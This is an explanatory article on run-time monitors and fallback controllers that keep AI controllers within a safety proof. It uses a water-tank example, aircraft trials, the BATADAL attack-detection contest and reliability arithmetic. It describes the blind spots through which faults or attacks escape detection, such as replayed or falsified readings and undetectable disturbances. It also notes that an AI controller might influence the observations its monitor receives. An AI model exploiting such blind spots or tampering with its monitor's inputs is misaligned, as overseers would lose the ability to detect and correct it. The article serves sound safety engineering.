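In another respect, the margin is larger than necessary, because it assumes that the AI controller does not respond to the rising water. A controller that reads the level every second and reduces its flow in response will exceed its limit by only one second's worth of hose water, or 0.3 litre. Widening the model to include the hose would then require a smaller margin than relying on detection. The full margin makes sense for systems that commit to their actions several seconds ahead, or for a power station that needs minutes to change its output.

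If the hose adds more than 1 litre per second, the fallback can't drain the water fast enough, and a larger margin only delays the overflow.

### Permission that expires

A fallback that waits for an alarm will wait forever if the monitor has frozen, as FirstEnergy's alarm program did before the 2003 blackout.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose finite-horizon deployment, which reverses this default by stopping the system after a limited time unless it passes verification again. A monitor can apply the same principle from second to second by renewing the AI controller's permission to operate each time the tank's readings pass. If no renewal arrives in time, the fallback takes over.

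Suppose each permission lasts 2 seconds. In the worst case, the monitor crashes just after renewing it and the hose starts at the same moment. The permission expires 2 seconds later, and the fallback acts 2 seconds after that. The hose has run for 4 seconds by then, so the margin of 1.3 litres is still enough. If a permission lasted a minute, the hose could add more water than the tank holds.

Short permissions cause needless handovers when messages get lost. If the monitor sends a renewal every second and one message in 10,000 is lost, a controller that needs every renewal will lose control about nine times a day. If each permission lasts 2 seconds, a single lost message doesn't cause a handover. Two lost in a row would, but if losses are independent, that happens only about once every three years.

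A longer permission can run alongside the short one and require more evidence. For example, the AI controller might lose its permission once a month unless a technician has checked the sensor with a dipstick and the engineers have confirmed that the certificate still covers the installed software.

The designer also has to decide when the AI controller may take over again. In black-box Simplex, it regains control as soon as one of its plans passes the check. That is reasonable after a bad command, but not after a failure of the model. Once the fallback has drained the tank, the level looks safe. If the AI controller then started refilling the tank with the hose still running, the alarm would sound again, and the two controllers could keep alternating. The fallback should keep control until somebody has turned off the hose, or until the verifier has proved the certificate for a model that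 includes the hose.

### Trials on aircraft and vehicles

DARPA, the US military's research agency, supported a demonstration on taxiing aircraft. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a neural network that uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline, so that the aircraft can steer. According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, the team built the demonstration on a Boeing platform called Deep Taxi.

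Three monitors estimate the same distance by conventional means. One uses GPS, another detects the painted line in camera images without machine learning, and the third adds up measured accelerations. The system relies on whichever has the highest confidence. It then predicts how far the aircraft will stray and commands it to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the estimates time to improve, so the aircraft stops on the runway less often.

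In *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020), the team caused failures on purpose. They trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The paper presents this as a demonstration of how a run-time assurance architecture could ensure safety, but a handful of runs is too few to estimate a failure rate. The defect was in the network, so the trial tested protection against a bad component more than against a bad world model. Taxiing is also easier than flight, because an aircraft on the ground can stop.

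*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 tests over five flights of a modified F-16 in September 2024. A human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force while a computer supervised.

The computer did not switch abruptly from one controller to the other. It kept predicting what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180-degree turn, its backup manoeuvre. From the smallest safety margin h along that path, it calculated a weight

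λ = e^(−βh)

where β sets how sharply the computer intervenes, and λ is 1 once the margin has gone. The aircraft then received a blend of commands, with weight 1 − λ on the pilot's and λ on the backup's. Far from any limit the pilot had nearly full control, and at a limit the computer did.

Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes. The aircraft stayed above its altitude floor of 18,700 feet and out of the forbidden airspace, but the g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g in several tests. The computer had kept its *commands* within the limits, which would have kept the g-force within them too if the aircraft had responded as simply as it does in the model. Singletary and colleagues suggest using a larger margin or a better model.

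The computer also began to intervene relatively far from the altitude floor, which reduced the space in which the pilot had full control, much as the tank's margin reduces its capacity. When the pilot kept pushing against a limit, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down as control passed between pilot and computer. Stronger intervention would have reduced the bobbing, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some authority. The aircraft can also fly under an AI pilot, but these tests did not include one.

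*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) aims to reduce needless handovers in obstacle perception by letting the verified part of the system share information with the learned part. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most such systems check only for immediate dangers, such as collisions. It adds a check on whether a command leaves the vehicle able to finish its journey within its remaining budget and without entering restricted areas. Ancel (2024) describes NASA drone flight tests in which the safety software runs independently of the autopilot, and either the software or a human pilot can start the emergency response.

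### What aviation guidance asks for

The most specific guidance is F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, whose 2021 edition the standards organisation ASTM lists as active. ASTM wrote it mainly for drones with components, including AI, that were not developed to normal aviation standards. It treats run-time monitoring as an alternative or supplement to design-time assurance. One of its examples is a system on US Air Force F-16s that takes control just before the aircraft would hit the ground. The unassured component in this example is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious.

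The table applies some of the standard's mandatory requirements to the tank.

| Requirement | For the tank |
|---|---|
| Set safety limits, and an earlier threshold at which the fallback takes over | 10 litres and 8.7 litres |
| Quantify all delays, from sensor input to the end of recovery | 2 seconds to detect, 2 to act, and the time needed to drain |
| Avoid harmful jolts when switching | Reversing the flow must not burst a pipe |
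| Have the fallback's output ready when the monitor selects it | The drain pump must not need a minute to start |
| Detect and handle failures of the safety components themselves | Permission that expires if the monitor crashes |

Designers must also work out the system's *coverage*, which is the set of situations where some monitor can detect the problem and some fallback can handle it. The system should be used only in those situations. A hose that adds 1.5 litres per second is outside the tank's coverage because the drain cannot remove the water fast enough, even though the monitor detects the hose at once. The coverage also excludes a hose that adds water too slowly for the monitor to detect, even if the drain could easily handle the flow.

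F3269 recommends, but does not require, keeping false alarms to an acceptable rate and preventing frequent switching back and forth. Designers should also not use monitoring as a substitute for a well-designed main component.

The standard comes close to requiring a model monitor. Before data reach the fallback or the safety monitor, the system must check them for *dynamic consistency* by comparing independent measurements using known models of behaviour. But ASTM intends this as a test of the data. If the tank's level rises faster than the pumps account for, the check might reject the sensor readings as invalid when they are right and a hose is also filling the tank. The designer would have to make sure a mismatch also counts as possible evidence against the world model.

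*GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, reports that the aviation bodies SAE and EUROCAE were still developing a joint standard for learned components in November 2026.

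## What the monitor cannot detect

A fallback controller that waits for an alarm gives no protection when the environment departs from the model without triggering one. Some of these departures are harmless because the safety proof already allows for them. Others invalidate the proof, and the tank could then flood unless a property monitor catches the problem.

### Departures that the proof already covers

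Suppose the engineers widen the tank's model to allow up to 0.3 litre per second of unexplained flow in either direction, and somebody leaves a hose running into the tank at 0.2. Every reading is consistent with the model, so the monitor raises no alarm. The certificate holds for any unexplained flow up to 0.3, so the hose cannot make the tank overflow.

With the original model, a monitor that compares only neighbouring readings can fail to raise an alarm about this hose either, but in that case the tank can overflow, because the proof assumes there is no hose. An operator who sees only that there is no alarm cannot tell the two situations apart without knowing what the proof assumes.

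Widening the model therefore strengthens the proof but makes the monitor raise fewer alarms. It also leaves the controller less room, because its rule tightens from u ≤ 9.9 − y to u ≤ 9.6 − y. The table shows the effect of different allowances when the monitor uses the rolling check.

| Unexplained flow allowed (litres per second) | Highest reading at which the controller may hold the level steady | Steady hoses that never raise an alarm | Longest time to detect a hose adding 0.6 litre per second |
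|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 litres | none | 1 second |
| 0.3 | 9.6 litres | up to 0.3 | 2 seconds |
| 0.5 | 9.4 litres | up to 0.5 | 5 seconds |
| 1.0 | 8.9 litres | up to 1.0 | never |

Above 1.0 there is no certificate at all, because the pumps cannot drain water that fast.

A hose that adds slightly more water than the model allows for becomes hard to catch. With an allowance of 0.3 litre per second, a hose adding 0.35 litre per second can run for 9 seconds before the alarm, compared with 2 seconds under the original model. This delay does little damage in the tank, because the controller makes room for 0.3 litre every second, so the level can exceed the brim by at most 0.05 litre in any one second. It may do more damage in a system with a tipping point, such as a power line that disconnects when it overheats.

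Mitsch and Platzer widen their own tank model because a monitor built from an exact one would call on the fallback rather often. Their wider model allows for a sensor error, pumps that deliver up to d times the commanded flow, and a clock that runs slow by a fraction c. With the numbers used here, the controller's limit becomes

u ≤ (9.9 − y)(1 − c) / d

If the pumps can deliver 10% too much and the clock can run 5% slow, the largest permitted flow at a reading of 9.0 falls from 0.9 to 0.78 litre per second. The same model allows the tank to drain at any rate, even through a leak with the outlet closed, and this does not lower the permitted flow. A modeller should allow generously for harmless deviations and weigh the added restrictions only when allowing for harmful ones.

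### When the readings cannot show the difference

Whether a monitor can *ever* detect a departure depends on what the sensors measure. According to the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026), an observer knows that a property holds only if it holds in every execution that fits the observations. For linear systems, in which the effects of separate causes simply add up, Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, turn this idea into an exact test. They wrote about attacks on power and water networks, but their equations treat leaks, failed pumps and broken sensors in the same way, as an unknown input u(t). (In this passage u is the disturbance, not the controller's flow, which does not affect the result.) In the simplest form, the equations are

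x′ = Ax + Bu

y = Cx + Du

Here x is the hidden state, x′ is its rate of change, y is the list of readings, and the four matrices describe the system. A disturbance is undetectable if, for some pair of starting states x₁ and x₂,

y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at every time t

The left side is the sensor output with the disturbance, and the right side is the output an undisturbed run would produce. The two runs may start from different states because the monitor has no independent record of where the system started.

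Suppose there are two tanks, A and B, with a sensor only in B. A pump moves water from A to B at whatever rate the controller commands. If somebody leaves a hose running in A, that tank fills and overflows, but the pump still delivers the commanded flow and B's level follows the prediction exactly, so no analysis of B's readings can reveal the hose.

Now replace the pump with an open pipe, through which water flows at 0.1 litre per second for every litre in A. Because the system is linear, one can subtract an undisturbed run from the disturbed one and study the difference. Write p and q for the differences in the levels of A and B, and h for the flow from the hose:

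p′ = h − 0.1p

q′ = 0.1p

If the hose were undetectable, q would be zero at all times. By the second equation, p would then be zero, and by the first, h would be zero too, so there would be no hose. With the pump, the terms in 0.1p disappear, so q stays at zero whatever the hose does. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that, in general, undetectable disturbances exist exactly when the system has *zero dynamics*, movements of the hidden state that don't affect the readings.

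The pipe makes the hose detectable, but not immediately. Suppose the hose adds 0.5 litre per second and the readings are exact, although the monitor still has to allow for errors of 0.1 litre. If the hose runs into B, the alarm sounds after 1 second. If it runs into A, the alarm takes 3 seconds, provided the monitor has A's starting level, because the extra water has to build up in A before much of it reaches B. Without the starting level, the first few readings could equally mean that A started fuller, and the alarm takes 6 seconds. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes the same three outcomes for a network of monitors in finance, where a departure shows at once, shows only after the system's own dynamics make it observable, or never shows.

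The theory also explains some known results about monitors. A test that examines each moment's readings separately, such as the bad-data test that grid operators use, cannot detect a disturbance to the state itself. A level of 4 litres is possible, and only the earlier readings show that it should have been 3. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that some set of k faults cannot be identified if and only if some set of at most 2k faults cannot be detected. This is why identifying one bad meter on a power line takes three meters. With only two, both can be wrong by the same amount and still agree, so two faults can go undetected and a single fault cannot be identified.

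In a linear system, a test signal changes the readings by the same amount whether or not a disturbance is present, so it cannot reveal a disturbance that the monitor would otherwise miss. It can still expose particular faults, such as a stuck sensor, whose reading no longer fits the model after the pumps add half a litre.

Departures that perfect sensors cannot detect remain undetectable with noisy ones, and noise can hide others. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) derives a limit that applies to every possible test. Suppose an action is safe in one state and dangerous in another, and the average readings in the two states differ by only 0.01 litre, while the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 litre. After 25 independent readings, the chance of wrongly refusing the action in the first state and the chance of wrongly allowing it in the second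 still add up to at least 0.5. More computation at run time does not lower this limit, so the designer has to accept some refusals of safe actions, accept some risk or obtain better measurements.

For the two tanks, a better measurement means a sensor in tank A. *Zero Dynamics Attack Detection and Isolation in Cyber-Physical Systems with Event-triggered Communication* (2025) instead connects auxiliary systems to the plant to reveal hidden movements. Adding more sensors of the same kind has a limited effect because their errors can share a cause. If half the variance of each sensor's error comes from a shared power supply, averaging 100 sensors reduces the standard deviation from 0.05 litre to about 0.036, and adding more cannot reduce it below 0.035.

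### Blind spots that remain with the right sensors

Even with a sensor in every tank, the monitor would miss some failures, including some that happen between readings. Suppose the tank holds 9.6 litres, the controller has commanded no flow, and a faulty pump runs forwards at full speed for half a second and then backwards for half a second. The level reaches the brim, 0.1 litre spills, and the tank ends the second at 9.5 litres. The reading has changed by 0.1 litre, which is within the sensor's error.

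*Model-Bounded Monitoring of Hybrid Systems* (Waga, André and Hasuo, 2021) treats this problem for two vehicles driving close together that report their positions every 10 seconds. The monitor uses a rough model of how fast the vehicles can move and checks whether any motion that fits both the model and the log includes a collision. In the example, it rules out a collision during the first 10 seconds but not during the next 10. If the rough model covers everything the vehicles can do, the absence of an alarm proves that they never collided, but an alarm may be false.

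The tank's flow is at most 1 litre per second in either direction, so the level between two readings can exceed their average by at most 0.5 litre, plus 0.1 for sensor error. This monitor would catch the faulty pump, but it would also raise a false alarm whenever the level is steady above 9.4 litres. With five readings a second, that threshold rises to 9.8 litres.

A faulty sensor's readings can also match the model, and Mitsch and Platzer's guarantee assumes that no sensor is faulty. If the sensor always reads 0.5 litres too low, the residuals stay normal while the controller fills the tank, which is full when the reading reaches 9.5 litres. The first unusual residual comes only after the tank starts to overflow, when the reading stops rising even though the pump is still adding water.

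Software can also hide a sensor failure from the monitor. Suppose a program replaces missing readings with the model's own forecasts so that the controller always has a number to work with. If the sensor's cable comes loose, the monitor will compare the model's forecasts with themselves and find no discrepancy. The monitor should therefore receive the raw readings, with the gaps left in. An AI controller may also influence the observations that reach the monitor, so some of them should come from independent sensors that the AI cannot control.

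The monitor also cannot detect changes in variables that the model leaves out. If one leg of the tank sinks into a soft floor, the water reaches the lowest part of the rim at 9.5 litres instead of 10. A sensor in the middle of the tank shows nothing unusual, and the equations for the flow still hold. Mitsch and Platzer's monitoring theorem allows any change in the tank's tilt or the water's temperature, because the model includes neither. *Reconstructive Authority Model* (2026) makes the same point about automated permission checks. If the recorded state omits the condition that makes an action unsafe, no mismatch appears, so even perfect enforcement does not stop the action.

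Some harm happens before the monitor can detect it. A burst water main that adds 3 litres per second fills 1.2 litres of spare room in 0.4 seconds. If the next reading comes later than that, the monitor will detect the burst only after water has reached the floor. Better detection does not solve this, so the designer has to slow the process down, leave more room or rely on the overflow pipe.

No comparison with observations can reveal an error in the safety specification. Suppose the tank supplies a fire sprinkler, but the specification requires only that the level not exceed 10 litres. A false alarm triggers the fallback, which drains the tank as designed. Every reading matches the model and the specification holds, so only someone who knows the tank's purpose would see that the building now has no water for a fire.

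### What a clean record is worth

A year without an alarm means about 31.5 million passed checks. Except where the monitor has blind spots, this is good evidence that the model described the tank accurately during that year, but much weaker evidence that it will do so next week, because a plumber may connect a new pipe.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) discusses a similar gap in aviation. An aircraft type may make about 1,000 test flights before certification and 100 million or more flights over its lifetime. Testing cannot support confidence in failure-free operation over that lifetime, but together with other assurance evidence it may support confidence in the first six months of a small fleet. Those months then provide evidence for the next six. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes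 staged deployments of autonomous vehicles that follow the same logic.

This way of building confidence depends on conditions staying much the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much an autonomous vehicle's record in one setting counts as evidence in another. In its example, the vehicle has completed 200 scenarios in the new setting without failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises a cautious estimate of confidence from 0.844 to about 0.899. Further driving in the old setting would hardly raise the estimate, because its upper limit depends on what the assessors assumed about the vehicle and the two settings.

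If the monitor has raised no alarms, that supports renewing the AI controller's permission for another short period, but it is a poor reason to remove the safety margin, which is there for events that have not happened yet.

### Can anyone build a good enough world model?

The sinking leg and the empty sprinkler are possibilities that the model's builders failed to consider. Critics of guaranteed safe AI expect such oversights to be common in the settings where AI could do the most harm.

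Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. For example, NASA engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could show that the program was free of certain internal faults, but not that the landing would succeed or that no transistor would fail. About half of all Mars missions have failed. By one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so even perfect software would leave about four fifths of it.

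Dickson thinks modelling is the hard part for the threats that worry people most. On this view, predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body for years. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data needed to start such a simulation are also missing. Mapping a millionth of a human brain took researchers years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dickson expected AI to help with the proofs much sooner than with the models or measurements. Somebody would also have to keep inspecting the physical machine to confirm that it is the one the proof describes.

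Hatfield-Dodds (2024) takes a milder position in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants a portfolio of safety methods, but thinks many papers on the subject substantially over-claim.

Supporters reply that a model can be useful without predicting everything, provided it does not rule out anything that can happen. It can include explicit uncertainty. "Unexplained inflow is at most 0.3 litre per second" does not predict a particular water level, but it is enough for a proof. For the virus, they would ask only whether any of its proteins could get it into a human cell, which means modelling a tiny patch of the cell's surface rather than a whole body. Because this test is cautious, it would also reject some useful gene therapies. A reader commenting on Dickson's essay similarly objects that the proposals it criticises were about blocking certain pathogens,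 not predicting the effects of arbitrary DNA.

Supporters also argue that every safety method relies on assumptions. Ordinary testing, for example, assumes that the future will resemble the tests. A formal model's assumptions are at least written down, so other people can dispute them.

There is a good deal of truth in both arguments, but the first relies on the claim that the model rules out nothing possible, which is itself a claim about the world and could be wrong. Dickson mentions that a DNA sequence might do harm by another route, such as insertion directly into a cell's DNA. A model of viruses entering cells could be very cautious about entry and still omit that route.

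Supporters also point to run-time monitoring as a further defence if the model is wrong. It helps a lot with a tank, because sensors measure the quantity that matters, a broken assumption usually shows up before it causes harm, and an adequate fallback is available. Monitoring then constantly tests the assumed limit of 0.3 litre per second. Much of a power grid is similar, although its operators have less time and more to measure.

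Monitoring offers little help with the virus. A monitor on the DNA synthesiser could confirm that the machine made the approved sequence, but not that the sequence is harmless, which is the assumption in doubt. The first evidence against that assumption might be a person falling ill, and a fallback controller cannot undo an infection. Dickson doubts that a modeller could even say which parts of the world, or whose minds, to include in a model of misinformation from a chatbot. Without predictions about them, the monitor cannot compute a residual.

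The two defences also conflict, because each new allowance makes the model more likely to be true but leaves the monitor less to detect. Adding allowances is worthwhile as long as the proof still holds, as it does for the tank up to 1 litre per second. A model loose enough to cover anything people might do with a chatbot's answer would probably also permit serious harm, so it would support neither a proof nor a useful alarm.

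The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Supporters recommend the approach for well-understood systems such as grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots. Dickson expects formal verification to keep making cars and drones safer, without guaranteeing that they never crash. They still disagree about cases such as DNA synthesis, where a narrow model might be enough or might omit a route to harm. Monitoring cannot resolve this in advance, because a monitor has no readings of variables that nobody thought to measure.

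## How much protection the extra layer adds

A model monitor reduces risk only to the extent that it catches dangerous departures from the world-model in time. Engineers can test the monitor to estimate how many it catches, then use that estimate to work out how much it reduces the whole system's risk.

### Testing a monitor

The usual test is to cause a fault on purpose. For the tank, a tester can run a hose or add a growing amount to a copy of the readings. The tester knows when the fault began, so the test measures the detection delay directly, but only for faults that somebody thought of.

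Recordings of real incidents can include events nobody anticipated. For example, one could replay the meter readings from the 2003 blackout to see when a new monitor raises the alarm. But serious incidents are rare, and few companies publish their data. A recording also can't show whether a fallback controller would have helped, because the recorded events don't respond to the controller's actions.

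A test should report both the false alarm rate and the detection delay. Security engineers add a third measure, the *largest undetected deviation*, which is how far someone could push the system off course without setting off the alarm. This can distinguish monitors that perform equally on the first two measures. The pairwise check and the rolling check both take one second to detect a hose adding 0.5 litre per second, and neither raises false alarms while the sensor stays within its stated error. But the pairwise check can miss about 12 litres in a minute, while the rolling check can miss at most 0.4 litre.

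### A contest on a simulated water network

The best-known comparison of such monitors is BATADAL, a 2017 contest that Taormina, Galelli and colleagues (2018) describe in *Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms*. Seven teams had to detect cyberattacks on a simulation of C-Town, a water network based on a real one, with seven tanks, 11 pumps and 429 pipes. They worked from hourly readings of 43 quantities, such as tank levels, pump flows and pressures.

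The teams received a year of normal data and a second set containing seven attacks, some of them labelled. The organisers then tested the entries on seven new attacks lasting 30 to 100 hours each. In a typical attack, a controller receives a false low reading and keeps its pumps running until a tank overflows. The attacker usually hides this from the operators by altering the reported level or by replaying readings from the same hour a day or two earlier.

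The score ran from 0 to 1. Half of it measured detection speed, calculated as the average share of each attack remaining when the first alarm sounded. The other half was the average of the share of attack hours flagged and the share of safe hours not flagged.

| Method | Score | Attacks detected | Attack hours flagged (of 407) | False-alarm hours (of 1,682) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical simulation of the network | 0.970 | 7 | 388 | 5 |
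| Outlier tests, a neural network and principal components | 0.949 | 7 | 375 | 69 |
| Principal components | 0.927 | 7 | 341 | 5 |
| Neural networks that forecast tank levels | 0.894 | 6 | 362 | 45 |
| Rule checks and a deep-learning model | 0.802 | 7 | 349 | 541 |
| Control rules, patterns and hydraulic relationships | 0.773 | 7 | 134 | 14 |
| Classifier trained on labelled attacks | 0.534 | 3 | 161 | 195 |

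(*Principal components* are the few patterns that account for most of the variation in normal data. Readings that do not fit them look suspicious.)

The winner was the only entry built around a full physical simulation, and it works like a model monitor. It first estimates customers' water use at every point in the network, because the readings do not include it. It then simulates the network with those estimates and examines the differences between the simulated and reported readings.

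This is encouraging for model monitors, but the winning team had an advantage that an engineer at a real waterworks would not have. The organisers had given every team the computer model of C-Town that generated the data, so the world model was almost exactly right apart from the attacks. Customers' demand was also unusually regular. Taormina and colleagues warn that uncertainty about pipe roughness, pump performance or demand could make the method harder to use on a real network. Three data-driven methods scored within 0.08 of the winner, so the contest does not settle which approach is better.

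The scoring penalizes false alarms only lightly. A monitor that sounds its alarm constantly scores 0.75, and the entry that raised false alarms for almost a third of the safe hours still scored 0.80. Attacks also took up a fifth of the test period, far more than in any real waterworks, so the share of alarms that were real in the test is a poor guide to the share in practice.

The speed score is the same for a two-hour attack detected after one hour and a ten-hour attack detected after five. It does not record whether the alarm comes before the tank overflows, which is what matters in this case.

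Seven attacks is also a very small sample. Even if they were chosen at random from all possible attacks, detecting all seven would show with 95% confidence only that the monitor detects at least 65% of attacks. To show that it detects at least 90% of attacks with the same confidence, it would have to detect 29 in a row.

Later users of the data found a flaw in the simulation. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) points out that one attack is supposed to make a tank overflow, yet the level returns to its normal cycle as soon as the attack ends. A real tank would need time to get rid of the excess water.

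### Real equipment and newer benchmarks

The Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) testbed in Singapore is a small working treatment plant. Its most widely used dataset covers seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks. The pumps, sensors and noise are real, so the main objection to BATADAL doesn't apply. But some sensors behave differently on the attack days even when no attack is under way, so a monitor can raise alarms about harmless changes.

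Many published results on SWaT also use a misleading scoring rule. If a monitor raises an alarm at any moment during an attack, the rule counts every moment of that attack as detected. A program that raises alarms at random in 1% of seconds has a 99.8% chance of raising at least one during a ten-minute attack, and it then gets credit for all ten minutes.

*AquaSense-ICS* (2026) criticises BATADAL for including no real measurements and no water chemistry. It offers a dataset that combines real sensor data with simulated hydraulics, chemistry and attacks. This dataset might help test contamination monitors, which BATADAL cannot test, but its designers still had to choose the attacks.

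BATADAL is still in use. In November 2026, Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour reported in *PIA* that an AI agent can write the monitor. The agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reads a description of the plant and proposes physical checks, such as the flow a pump should produce at a given pressure. It tests each one on normal data and on artificially shifted readings, then keeps the useful checks. The finished monitor has about twenty formulas that an engineer can read, and it runs without the language model.

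The researchers report *F1*, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the monitor flags most attack hours and most of its alarms are real. On the test attacks, the agent's monitors averaged 0.878. The best of six statistical and deep-learning methods the team ran for comparison reached 0.504.

That gap exaggerates the progress since 2017. Calculated from the contest's published counts, the F1 scores of its top four entries were 0.97, 0.88, 0.91 and 0.89, all at least as good as the agent's. But those teams had the network model and examples of earlier attacks, and the agent had neither. The agent's real advance is in reducing effort, since designing a monitor took a little over three minutes.

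The agent needed the data as well as its knowledge of physics. When it wrote the checks from the plant's description alone, F1 fell by 0.28. Its monitors also flagged only 19% of the hours of the last attack. That attack sent a false tank level to a controller while the level shown to operators stayed in its normal range. The winning simulation of 2017 detected it within a few hours.

### The arithmetic of defence in depth

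Suppose the tank's world model fails in a dangerous way with probability 0.01 a year. The monitor catches 90% of these failures in time, and the fallback controller then works 99% of the time. Without the monitor, each such failure would cause an overflow. With it, the yearly risk is

0.01 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.99) = 0.0011

The extra layer therefore reduces the risk about ninefold. But some failures never show in the readings at all, such as a sensor that always reads too low. If these make up 30% of the total, and the 90% applies only to the rest, the risk is

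0.01 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.99) = 0.0038

Now the monitor reduces the risk by a factor of less than three. The next table shows what various improvements would achieve from there.

| Change | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0038 |
| Fallback works 99.9% of the time instead of 99% | 0.0037 |
| Monitor catches 99% of visible failures instead of 90% | 0.0031 |
| Invisible failures fall from 30% to 10% | 0.0020 |

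Even a perfect monitor with a perfect fallback could not bring the risk below 0.003 while 30% of failures stay invisible. A second sensor that makes more failures visible is therefore a better use of money than a more sophisticated test of the same readings.

All these inputs are hard to measure. The invisible share is the hardest, because tests tend to use faults that the engineers expect to see in the readings. The BATADAL results don't establish the 90% figure either, since seven detected attacks support only 65%. At 65%, with no invisible failures, the yearly risk would be 0.0036.

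### Why layers fail together

Multiplying 0.9 by 0.99 assumes that the fallback is as reliable after a detected failure as at any other time. Suppose that one failure in ten is a fault in the pump that the fallback needs to drain the tank. The monitor detects these faults as reliably as any others, but the fallback can do nothing about them. With no invisible failures, the yearly risk is 0.0020 instead of 0.0011.

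Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, and the tank has several possible sources of it. The proof and the monitor use the same world model, so a variable missing from the model can invalidate the proof without affecting any residual. The controller and the monitor may also read the same sensor, in which case a reading that is too low causes errors in both.

A natural response is to have separate people build the layers. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether this makes failures independent. They asked students at two American universities to write a program from the same specification without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The 27 resulting versions had each passed 200 acceptance tests, and Knight and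 Leveson ran every version on a million random cases.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in fewer than 130 of the million cases. Two or more actually failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

The students made similar mistakes because parts of the problem are easy to get wrong in the same way. For example, one can check whether three points lie on a straight line by looking at the angle they form, but more than one student remembered that the angle could be zero and forgot that it could be 180 degrees. About half of the faults affected two or more programs, and in the preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities.

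The experiment covered one problem and short programs, written mostly by people with little professional experience. After supporters of the method objected, Knight and Leveson pointed out in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had tested only whether versions fail independently. A second version may still prevent many failures, but nobody can work out how many by multiplying the two failure rates.

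Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. Butler and Finelli of NASA argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the failure rates very reliable systems need, because joint failures would be too rare to count.

The question has come up again because language models have made extra versions easy to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with generating many programs from one specification. If a single language model writes both the controller's software and the monitor, the two may well share more mistakes than the programs written by Knight and Leveson's students, who had different educations.

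### A monitor simple enough to be perfect

Multiplying is legitimate in one situation. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) considers a complex main system, A, and a second system, B, that is simple enough to have no faults. Either can bring the plant to a safe state. For example, the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has a protection system with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired backup.

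Let p_A be the probability that A fails when the plant needs it, and p_B the probability that B is *imperfect*, meaning that it has at least one fault that could ever make it fail. Then

probability that both fail ≤ p_A × p_B

A perfect B never fails, so both can fail only if B is imperfect. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails every time A does, and the probability that both fail is the probability that A fails on this occasion and B is imperfect. Whether B has a fault is a fixed fact about its design. Once p_A is known, that fact gives no further information about whether A will fail on this occasion, so the probability that both fail is p_A multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect.

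This argument does not work for two systems that both fail occasionally. Some situations are difficult for any design, so a failure of one system is a sign that the situation is difficult. A design fault in B, by contrast, is present whether the situation is easy or difficult.

In practice, nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and doubts about them can be linked. If A fails in testing, an assessor may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the requirements, which would affect B too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for causes that would defeat both:

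C + p_A × p_B

They suggest plausible values of 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for p_A and 10⁻² for p_B, which give a total of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Half of that comes from C, so making B ten times less likely to be imperfect would cut the total by less than half. In a follow-up about backups that are only "quasi-perfect", Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues find that the link between an assessor's two doubts is still a difficulty.

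A monitor differs from a backup because it only watches a main system that runs all the time. Littlewood and Rushby's limit on the rate of undetected dangerous failures becomes

M + F × P

M is the rate of failures in parts that the main system and the monitor share, such as sensors. F is the rate of the main system's other dangerous failures, and P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect. For the tank, suppose M is 0.001 a year, F is 0.01 a year and P is 0.001. The limit is then 0.00101 a year, nearly all of it from the shared sensor. A second sensor that reduces M to 0.0001 a year lowers the limit to 0.00011 a year.

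Applying this formula to a model monitor requires accounting for the monitor's blind spots. A machine-checked proof is good evidence that the monitor's program computes its check correctly, so P can be small for programming errors. But a perfect program can still run a check that misses some dangerous departures. Littlewood and Rushby say that how closely a check matches the event it stands for varies from case to case, so engineers have to measure it as reliability. Verifying the code therefore doesn't reduce the 30% of failures that are invisible in the earlier calculation.

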